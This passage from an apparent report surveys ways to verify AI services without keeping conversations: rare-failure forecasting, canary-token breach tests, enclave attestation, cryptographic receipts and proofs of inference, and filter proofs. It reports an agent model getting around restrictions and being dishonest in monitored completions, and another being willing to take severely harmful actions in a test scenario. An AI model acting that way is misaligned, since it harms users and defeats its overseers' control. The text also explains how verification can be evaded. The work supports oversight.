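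They tested their classifiers against human ratings, which makes their figures easier to assess than OpenAI's. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and more than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. But one level is the difference between "moderate" and "severe", so a classifier could pass this test and still badly miscount severe cases. The 95% confidence interval for distortion that actually happened runs from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts only for sampling error. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate of the whole process would move the estimate outside that interval.

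The average also depends on what people use the model for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. A bank that uses Claude for programming can't assume the consumer average applies to it. The study could not detect failures that span several sessions, because privacy rules limited the researchers to one transcript at a time.

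For AI agents, the published rates are lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's after-the-fact monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single outputs) and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Even with a perfect monitor, supporting the second figure, two in a million, would take 1.5 million completions with no clear dishonesty. The rate per task can also be much higher than the rate per completion. An agent may produce 1,000 completions during one long task, and if each had a 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction, nearly one task in ten would include a violation.

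All of these estimates required software or people to process the text of real conversations, and checking the software's accuracy required conversations that people could read and label.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting rare failures without waiting for millions of conversations, by extracting more information from each test. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability can be measurable even if the prompt has never yet caused a failure.

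The method uses extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The researchers measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high. If the points fall roughly on a straight line, the researchers extend the line to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

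Suppose, for illustration, that the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. On a straight line, the worst in 10,000 would have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts without a failure would still have good reason to expect failures after release.

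Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, that share fell to 72%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

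A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is still much better than knowing only that 900 tests found nothing. Its main weakness is that it holds only if future prompts resemble the test prompts. The researchers did not study what happens when they differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. They also did not test forecasts for sets more than a thousand times larger than the sample, though a popular service may handle billions of requests. The line is fitted to ten points, so a few unusual prompts can change its slope.

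Extrapolation is least reliable when a failure depends on circumstances that the sample doesn't contain. For example, decades of river levels can help predict a large flood, but not a dam collapse. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents similarly depended on mixed signals about what was real, which no earlier test had included. When Anthropic later built an exercise with similar features, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The failure was rare across all of Claude's work because the circumstances were rare, but a few dozen tests that recreated them would have exposed it.

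Jones and colleagues suggest getting a representative set of prompts from records of past use or a small trial release. A service that deletes its conversations has no such records. It could instead score each prompt while it is in memory and keep only the highest scores, and the researchers propose using their method for live monitoring. But the service would have to decide in advance which behaviour to score. For behaviour that can't be recognised from a fixed phrase, it would also need to run the model many times on the same prompt. In one experiment, the researchers generated 100 replies to each prompt, and 500 where too few prompts had produced any failures.

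## Secure enclaves and remote attestation: proof of which program ran

A service can score conversations while they are in memory, publish the totals and delete the text. Anyone who relies on those totals has to trust that the provider ran the scoring program and deleted the text. Most providers currently only promise that they did, but both are facts about software, so in principle a provider could prove them without showing anyone a conversation.

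### Testing a promise of deletion

The industrial security company Dragos tested such promises in 2026 and found that some did not hold (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). From July to November, its team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained canary tokens, which are fake secrets planted to reveal anyone who uses them. These tokens were unique web links and login keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud platform. If someone used one, Dragos could work out which prompt they had read.

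Attackers had been stealing prompts from inside three hosting companies, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), some of the stolen prompts were sent with the zero data retention (ZDR) setting. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including some the provider rejected before a model ran. They were evidently copying text as it arrived, so deleting it promptly would not have prevented the theft.

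Some companies also kept text or passed it on themselves. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for ZDR or no data collection. An opened link doesn't prove long storage, because software could have followed it while handling the request. In another case, somebody posted a prompt's link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

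Customers may not know which companies handle their text. The Hacker News reported that one routing service had quietly forwarded some of its traffic to a marketplace where sellers offered cheap access to models and logged the traffic they handled.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, dropped three of those companies after the study. It also announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models) had lost their zero data retention (ZDR) status. According to Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026), the researchers had flagged only some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter removed the status from the others as a precaution. OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests continuously.

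Canary tokens can disprove a provider's promise to delete prompts but can't confirm it, because a provider that saves every prompt and never uses the secrets inside would pass the test indefinitely. Customers who want evidence of deletion need a way to see what the provider's software does.

### How an enclave works

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so data-centre staff who copied it would get scrambled data. Early enclaves held one small program, but newer ones from Intel and AMD can hold a whole virtual machine (an operating system and everything that runs on it), which gives them enough memory for a language model.

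When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The software then creates a new pair of encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays inside the enclave.

Next, the chip uses its own secret key, which nobody can extract, to sign a statement containing the hash and the public key. This signed statement is called a remote attestation, and an outsider can use it to learn exactly which program the enclave loaded.

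The user's device checks the attestation before it sends anything. It verifies the signature using the chip maker's public key, then compares the hash with a public list of approved builds (finished versions of the program). If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the prompt so that only this enclave can read it. The signed attestation must include the enclave's public key. Otherwise, the operator could show the user an attestation from a machine running an approved build and collect the prompt on a different one.

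The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, are usually too large or too valuable to include in a public build. The enclave can load them separately, compute their hash and stop if it doesn't match the expected value. A user can then confirm that today's model is the same as last week's without seeing the weights.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the prompt has to leave the central processor, and a GPU without its own protection would expose the prompt. Nvidia's H100 and some other GPUs have a confidential mode, in which the two processors set up an encrypted channel and the GPU produces its own attestation. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open research system for private AI services that combines the evidence from both processors into a single token, which the user's device checks.

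### A faithful copy of a fallible model

Attestation shows which program and weights the service loaded. If the source code is public, an expert can build it, confirm that the result has the attested hash, and read the code to check that nothing in it writes prompts to a disk or sends them elsewhere. The program also has to erase less obvious traces, such as the intermediate calculations that servers keep to avoid repeating work. *OpenPcc* cites research showing that these are enough to reconstruct a prompt. Passing these checks is much better evidence of zero retention than a contract is.

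However, attestation does not show whether the answers were good. Suppose that in case A, where the AI tells a parent to give a toddler ten times the safe dose of painkiller, the parent's phone checked the attestation correctly. The chip was genuine, the program was the approved build, the weights were those of the advertised model, and the server erased the conversation afterwards. The attestation would have looked the same if the AI had given the right dose.

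Attestation would help somewhat with an investigation, but only if the parent kept the reply, since otherwise nobody would know there was anything to investigate. Investigators could find out which model the service was running and ask that model the same question many times to see how often it makes the mistake. They could also rule out some explanations, such as the provider quietly switching to a cheaper model.

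Enclaves don't make it easier to detect patterns across conversations, such as the bank assistant's bias in case B, because an enclave runs a model the same way whether or not the model is biased.

Attestation is most useful for checking that the safeguards were running. Anthropic's contractor platforms had their biological-weapons classifiers off for eleven months. If the platforms had published attestations during that time, and the hash had covered the setting that switched off the classifiers, an outsider could have noticed the gap almost immediately. An enclave can also hold a second AI that reviews conversations. The attestation would then show that the reviewer was loaded, but not that it judged well.

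### What outsiders can inspect

Several large companies run AI in enclaves, but they differ in how much they let outsiders see.

| Service | Hardware | Public evidence about the software |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips | Attestations, finished builds in a public log, part of the source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | Attestations, but neither builds nor source code |
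| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs | A security audit |
| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted tier | Intel or AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs | Attestation reports; Cohere plans to release the source code |
| OpenPcc (research prototype) | Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs | Attestations and all the source code |

Apple's service handles the requests that its Apple Intelligence features send to the cloud. It routes them through another company's relay, so someone who broke into one of Apple's servers could not link a request to a user's internet address. Researchers can inspect the builds Apple publishes, but *OpenPcc* points out that they can't recreate them, because Apple has released only part of the source code and of the build process. Apple also designs the chips, certifies them and runs the service, so a user who doubts Apple has to rely on Apple's own signature.

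*OpenPcc* makes the same criticism of Google, although its comparison table lists Google as keeping those roles separate. The larger problem is that Google publishes no build of its service. A hash can show that Google runs the same program every day, but outsiders cannot tell what the program does.

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp could offer features such as message summaries without Meta reading the messages. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), the design shuts out the server's operating system, the software that manages its virtual machines, and Meta's administrators. In September, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* that Meta is also bringing the system to its AI glasses.

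Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, added enclaves to its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026. Intel holds the approved hashes and checks each machine against them when it starts, so Cohere doesn't certify itself. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner (2026) cites a Cohere director who said that every reply comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether the hardware is checked for each request or only at startup. If the check happens only at startup, the report would not reveal an intruder who got in later.

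Privacy of this kind no longer has to be slow. In tests with a small model, Llama-3 8B, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, OpenPcc's software added less than 10% to the time the GPU needed for its part of the work. Checking attestations added only a few milliseconds per request, because the system reuses each result for a while. These figures leave out any slowdown from the confidential hardware itself. Cohere charges nothing extra for its encrypted tier, which suggests that the full cost is tolerable, although a company may set prices below cost to win customers. By comparison, one system that computes directly on encrypted text, without an enclave, produces about 0.2 tokens (pieces of words) per second.

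### Signing the result of a safety test

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to attach some evidence about behaviour to an attestation. When a company publishes its score on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method, the public must trust that it ran the test properly and on the model it sells. Auditors, in turn, worry that a developer who sees the questions in advance can prepare the model for them.

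In one scheme, the developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program. Both check the enclave's attestation first, and neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall score and a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. The statement goes into a public log.

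When a user later opens a conversation, another enclave fetches the statement from the log, loads the model and aborts if the hash doesn't match. Each reply comes with an attestation linking it to the prompt, the model and the score. If the reply is bad, the user can take the attested reply to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The researchers built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. Nitro Enclaves did not support GPUs and had little memory, so the researchers compressed the model and ran it on CPUs. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the uncompressed model running on a GPU outside any enclave.

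| | Compressed model in an enclave | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave version cost about 48 times as much per token, mostly because it ran without a GPU. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the price of running the model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues think a production version on confidential GPUs could cost as little as five times the ordinary price.

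Speed limits how much such an audit can prove. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 requires 30,000 answers without a failure. At 300 tokens per answer, one prototype machine would need about eight weeks to produce them, compared with half a day for the GPU. A test of 500 prompts with no failures would only rule out rates above about 0.6%. The compressed model gave 12 toxic replies to 500 prompts (2.4%), so its true rate on that kind of prompt could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 4%.

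A signed score also covers only what the benchmark tested. A model could have an excellent, properly attested score for avoiding toxic replies and still get a toddler's medicine dose wrong, because the benchmark had no questions about doses. The scheme does prevent a company from inventing a score, testing one model and selling another, or mixing up its results by mistake. The guarantee is weaker if the developer has a compressed model audited but serves the full one, which the design allows. The log then shows that the audited model is a compressed version of the one in service, and users have to assume that the two behave alike.

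### Attested services that still leaked

Two companies that sell enclave-based AI suffered break-ins in autumn 2026, and neither break-in required defeating the chip. Phala, which runs models only in enclaves, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped, according to Miller (2026) in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had not named the three by 1 December, though OpenRouter's announcement links to an incident report from Phala. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection, and the attackers also got into a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Miller argues that the enclave would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

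NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the company's models inside the enclave. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests on one server as it processed them, including requests in confidential mode. An attestation of that server would have correctly identified the program, even though the program contained the flaw.

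Outsiders had come close to finding the security hole. A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every version of the service's software since July, dozens in all. In August, it noted that SGLang's controls had no password, but it missed the two flaws that let the attacker reach and exploit them. Volunteers have also reviewed Venice, a service that resells access to enclave-based models, four times since March. All four reviews, including one by Miller, missed a weakness that would have let an insider at Venice read the replies.

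Publishing code doesn't guarantee that a skilled person will find its faults in time. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice depend on. None of the providers he knows of rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in their enclave-based services.

Meta hired auditors before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several vulnerabilities that compromised the system's privacy, all of which Meta has since patched. A summary by thenote.app counts eight of them as high severity. In some cases, the system loaded data after the measurement had finished, so an operator could have changed that data without changing the hash. The system also failed to check properly whether the chip had the latest security fixes. Meta has far more money and security staff than Phala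 or NEAR AI, yet auditors still found serious faults in its design.

### How far to trust the hardware

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that an enclave separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. A user who distrusts the first company must trust the second. A thief who stole the chip maker's signing keys, or a government that forced the company to use them, could produce attestations for programs that never ran. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose whose signature to believe. This makes results harder to forge, but it also puts the model and the test questions on more hardware, and a single broken enclave could leak them.

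Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack secure enclaves, either through physical access to the machine or through side channels, which are indirect clues about its activity. They will probably find more. These attacks matter more for checking a provider's conduct than for keeping out thieves, because the provider under suspicion may own the machines or have staff near them. Attestations cover the chip's internal software, so users can refuse hardware with known flaws, but they are still exposed to flaws that the chip maker hasn't yet discovered or fixed.

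Each software update changes the hash, and the provider usually decides which builds go on the approved list, so a dishonest provider could approve a build that copies prompts. If the list is public and nobody can quietly remove entries, the bad build stays there for anyone to find, and the provider can't secretly serve a special build to one customer whose software checks the list. Miller notes that such logs also let auditors determine later what ran on a particular day. This is very useful when the conversations are gone, provided someone can read the builds.

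Civil-liberties groups object to the whole approach for private messages. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Electronic Frontier Foundation, September 2026), Portnoy and Klosowski question whether enclaves on a company's servers solve the problem. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's device. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which introduces an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, goes further, calling the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against a company as powerful as Meta. It treats local processing as the minimum for anyone who wants AI in their chats.

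That is a strong argument for encrypted messaging, where a company's server would otherwise never receive readable messages. It is weaker for a hospital that already sends text to a hosted model under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract. The strongest models won't fit on the hospital's own computers, and without an enclave, the provider could start saving prompts by changing one setting. With a well-built enclave and a public log, the provider would have to publish a build that reveals the change, find a flaw in the software or attack the chip.

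### Who offers attestation

Most people who use AI have no attestation to check. On OpenRouter, which handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, Miller estimates that enclave-based providers together handle 0.5% or less of the total. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell attestation as a distinguishing feature, and the Brave browser's assistant, Leo, now runs on NEAR AI's service. Cohere offers attestation to Model Vault customers, and Apple, Google and Meta use it for some features of their own products.

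OpenAI and Anthropic have published designs for private AI services. OpenAI was testing private inference in November 2026, while *OpenPcc* describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview with no deployable implementation. A bank that uses either company's ordinary hosted models under ZDR therefore still relies on the contract for assurance that the provider deletes the text.

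## Cryptographic proofs and receipts: proof of what was computed or said

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's maker. A provider can prove some facts about a conversation without special hardware, including exactly what the AI said, as long as somebody still has the text.

### One fingerprint for four conversations

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a text without revealing it. To make one, the provider adds a long random number to the text and hashes the result. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash, so the provider can't substitute a different text later. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing a short conversation and confirming the guess by hashing it.

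A hash tree combines many commitments into one. Suppose a provider handles four conversations in a day and computes a commitment to each, h₁ to h₄. It hashes these in pairs to get h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), then hashes the two results to get the root, R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄). The provider publishes R, gives each user their random number and the hashes they will need to recompute R, and deletes all four conversations.

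The third user keeps her conversation, her random number, h₄ and h₁₂. A year later she complains that the AI gave her dangerous advice, and the provider suggests that she made it up. An investigator hashes her text and random number to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get R. If the result matches the published root, her copy is genuine, because changing even one digit would have produced a different result. The investigator learns nothing about what the other three users wrote.

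With a million conversations, each user would need only 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes, because each level up the tree halves the number of branches. The user's software should run the check as soon as the root appears, since a dishonest provider could have committed to different text.

If the third user loses her copy, R shows at most that some data existed before the provider published R. Nobody can recover the original text from a hash, or tell whether the hash came from good advice, bad advice or random characters.

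### Message franking

Encrypted messengers have a similar problem with abuse reports. The company can't read the messages, so it can't tell whether someone who reports a threat has invented it. Facebook uses message franking to solve this for encrypted chats in Messenger.

The sender's app commits to the message, then encrypts the message together with the random number used in the commitment. Facebook's server sees the commitment but not the message. It uses a secret key to compute a tag that covers the commitment, the sender, the recipient and the time, and forwards everything to the recipient. The recipient's app decrypts the message and rejects it if it doesn't match the commitment. To report the message, the recipient sends Facebook the text, the random number and the tag. Facebook can then confirm who sent the text without having kept a copy.

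An AI provider could use a simpler method, because it both writes and delivers the reply. It could sign a hash of the prompt, the reply, the model's version and the time, send the signature to the user as a receipt, and delete the text. In case A, the parent could then prove that the AI recommended ten times the safe dose.

Only Facebook can check its tags, because only Facebook has the key. That would be a poor design for AI, where the provider may be under suspicion and could deny that a tag was valid. A public-key signature is better, since anyone can check it, but a thief who stole a signed conversation could also prove that it was genuine.

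The receipt also has to cover the whole conversation. Otherwise, a user could ask the model to write a villain's lines and then report the lines without the request.

### Proving which model answered

A signed receipt shows what the provider sent, but the provider could name one model in the receipt and run a cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model) can rule this out. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, W. For each prompt x and reply y, it proves that y = F(W, x, r), where F is the model's calculation and r is the random seed for choosing words. The checker needs x and y but never sees W.

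To prove what a model computed, the provider first has to turn the model into a calculation with exactly one right answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that does this by rounding the weights and all intermediate values to whole numbers and replacing functions such as exponentials with lookup tables. The server records every intermediate value and commits to the record with a hash tree. For a passage of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, the record contains about 600 billion values.

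Next, the provider proves that these values fit together. Repeating every multiplication would take as long as running the model, so proof systems rely on random checks. Freivalds' algorithm is a simple example for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation. To check that AB = C, the checker picks a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Cv. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the standard way of computing AB takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million. If the entries of v are drawn from a large enough range, a wrong C will almost never pass. Sable and similar systems use a more complex method of the same kind, called sumcheck, so the checker doesn't have to read the matrices.

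The random numbers come from a hash of the provider's commitments. This means the provider can't see the questions before fixing its answers, and anyone can check the proof later without contacting it.

These systems do arithmetic modulo a prime number, so large values wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3, so a dishonest provider could record 3 where the true value is 15. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and also checks that no value gets large enough to wrap around.

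### What these proofs cost

Until recently, proofs for large models were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that an older system, zkLLM, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, whereas newer systems can prove a whole passage at once. General-purpose tools are still slow on ordinary processors. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger one.

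Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and introduced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion weights, all used |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
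| Cost compared with running the model | About 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Longest passage | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The speeds and overhead ratios are not directly comparable, because the teams used different GPUs and measured against different serving software, but proving has become much faster. According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof of the same Llama model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it handles 24 requests together.

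Proving a reply costs 72 times as much as inference, so providers are unlikely to prove every one. Proving a random one in 1,000 would add only 7–9% to the computing bill, which seems affordable, but the provider would have to keep the text until the proof was ready. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a time of nearly four minutes for a batch of 24, so a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract would need a small exception.

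FlashProve also proves less than its headline suggests. Solberg, whose system competes with it, notes that by default each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice to follow a passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Neither setting would detect that the provider had cut a reply short. Sable covers every token, the random choice of words, and the point where the reply stops, but its proofs would gradually leak the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

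Both systems prove computations by an integer version of a model, which differs slightly from the version companies normally run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the standard version only 86% of the time. The different wording isn't necessarily worse, and integer versions of two newer Qwen models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the proofs would describe what customers received only if the provider served them the integer version.

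The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol's main guarantees. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report, says there are no plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other lab.

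### Proving only part of the work

Faster schemes commit to the whole calculation but check only a random part of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to every intermediate value with a hash tree, then reveals the values and weights along a randomly chosen path through the network. For a model with seven billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. One check could easily miss a small change, and it exposes some of the weights.

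*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes random checks that hide the weights and work on the ordinary floating-point model, so the provider doesn't have to serve an integer version. If a share σ of the computation is bad and the proof checks k random pieces, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. If half the computation is bad and the proof checks 105 pieces, the chance of missing it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that could make 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of escaping detection.

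The weakness is in the choice of σ. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that realistic cost-cutting, such as switching to a smaller model, affects much more than half. The default is therefore reasonable for catching a provider that cuts costs, but it gives little protection against deliberate tampering. Adding a zero to a child's dose might change one token, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the system's guarantees.

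The prototype is also at an early stage. Proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time, at a setting with about a one-in-a-million chance of missing a cheat.

Alternatively, an enclave can check the work of an ordinary GPU. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, built such a system and found zkLLM about 100 times slower than theirs.

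### Re-running a sample of replies

An auditor who has the model can rerun some of the prompts instead of using cryptographic proofs. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for one reply in 100, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of those replies more than 99% of the time.

The comparison is difficult because the same model can give different replies to the same prompt. The provider can reproduce the deliberate randomness by recording the random seed, but rounding is harder to control because it depends on the order in which numbers are added. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs add millions of numbers, and the order can change with the hardware or with how many other customers' requests the server is processing.

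The differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. To keep one disagreement from affecting the rest of the comparison, an auditor can feed the provider's actual reply into the model and check each token against what the model would have chosen at that point.

The test is therefore statistical. Suppose 1% of an honest server's tokens differ from the auditor's, compared with 5% for a cheaper model. Over 1,000 tokens, the auditor would expect about ten mismatches from the honest server and 50 from the cheaper model, a gap far too large to be chance. *DiFR* describes a test of this kind that uses the same seed. In TOPLOC, the server instead saves compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate values, and the auditor recomputes the values and accepts small differences.

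Re-running requires the prompt, the reply and the weights. Song argues that it can't help an ordinary customer of a closed model, who doesn't have the weights. Under ZDR, an outside auditor usually doesn't have the prompt or the reply. The provider could re-run a random sample before deleting it, but outsiders would have to trust the provider's account of the results. Alternatively, an auditor could send its own prompts from ordinary-looking accounts, keep the replies and re-run them at the provider's offices. This requires no customer data, but it fails if the provider recognises the auditor's accounts and treats them differently.

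### Proof that a filter ran

A hospital may care more about whether a safety filter checked a reply than about which model wrote it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove this for each reply. A developer puts an open-source filter inside an enclave, along with a program that passes all the agent's messages through it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards. The enclave then signs a statement containing the hash of the filter program and a hash of the user's input and the agent's reply.

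The user recomputes both hashes and checks the signature, which takes about five milliseconds. The check caught every attempt by Jin and colleagues to change the filter's code, the signed statement or the reply. Filtering and generating replies took 25–38% longer than on an ordinary server, and the machine cost about 18 times as much per hour.

The signature doesn't depend on whether the filter was right. One of the filters in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in a test set, and 41% of the items it flagged as unsafe were safe. At that rate, about five in ten unsafe replies would get through, each with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such proofs as proof of safety. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also test replies against it until harmful ones get past.

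The prototype had another gap. Llama Guard ran on an outside company's server, so the enclave proved that the program had sent the text for checking, but not that the server had run the right model. A proof of inference could show that too, but would take much more computation. It could also hide the conversation from whoever checks the proof. The provider would commit to the text, prove that a particular classifier had labelled it harmless, and then delete it.

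*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no filtering algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour while allowing every program without it. This follows from a classic limit on what computers can decide about programs. But the theorem covers all possible programs, so a filter could still be very accurate on the requests a hospital actually receives.

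### Conversations missing from the log

A proof about logged traffic doesn't show that no other traffic existed. This is called the completeness problem. Suppose the provider in the hash-tree example had five conversations that day but left out the fifth. The root would still be valid, and the other four users could still verify their copies. A company could also prove that a filter ran on every reply from nine servers while a tenth server ran without one.

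Razzaq lists enforcing the use of approved models as one application of FlashProve. A regulator could use the proofs to confirm that certain replies came from an approved model, but not that all the company's replies did. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production, but Ansari found that their readiness depends on the cooperation of the company running the model.

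Receipts let users check that their own conversations are in the published tree. If 1% of users check, a provider that left out 300 conversations would have about a 95% chance of being caught, but only about a 1% chance if it left out one. The method also fails if the user wants the conversation hidden, as a criminal using the model for an attack would.

A counter can reveal deleted entries. If an enclave numbers each request and the records run 41, 42, 44, somebody removed number 43. The counter has to survive restarts, or the operator could reset it and use the same numbers twice. It also counts only the requests that reach that enclave.

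A public append-only log keeps the provider from changing earlier entries unnoticed. If four more conversations arrive the next day, the provider can publish a new root, H(R, h₅₆₇₈), where h₅₆₇₈ is the root for the new four. Anyone who saved R can check that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. Web browsers already use such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. A dishonest provider could still show different roots to different people, so users or independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive.

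None of these methods would find a separate server that issues no receipts and writes to no log. To find one, an inspector has to look at the physical equipment, for example by comparing the log with the electricity the data centre used and the number of tokens its processors could have produced. But at a data centre that produces a billion tokens a day, a 3% error in the estimate could hide 30,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each.

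Inspectors could also make repeated surprise visits. An inspector who visits on 30 random days in a year has about a 96% chance of finding an unlogged server that runs one day in ten. If the server ran on only one day of the year, the chance would be about 8%.

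## Automated review in a sealed environment, and what may leave it

A provider could go beyond proving that a filter ran by having an AI model read every conversation inside an enclave and release only an agreed result. For a hospital's chatbot, that result might be a single monthly count of answers that gave a wrong dose. No person would read the conversations, and attestation would show which reviewing program the enclave had loaded.

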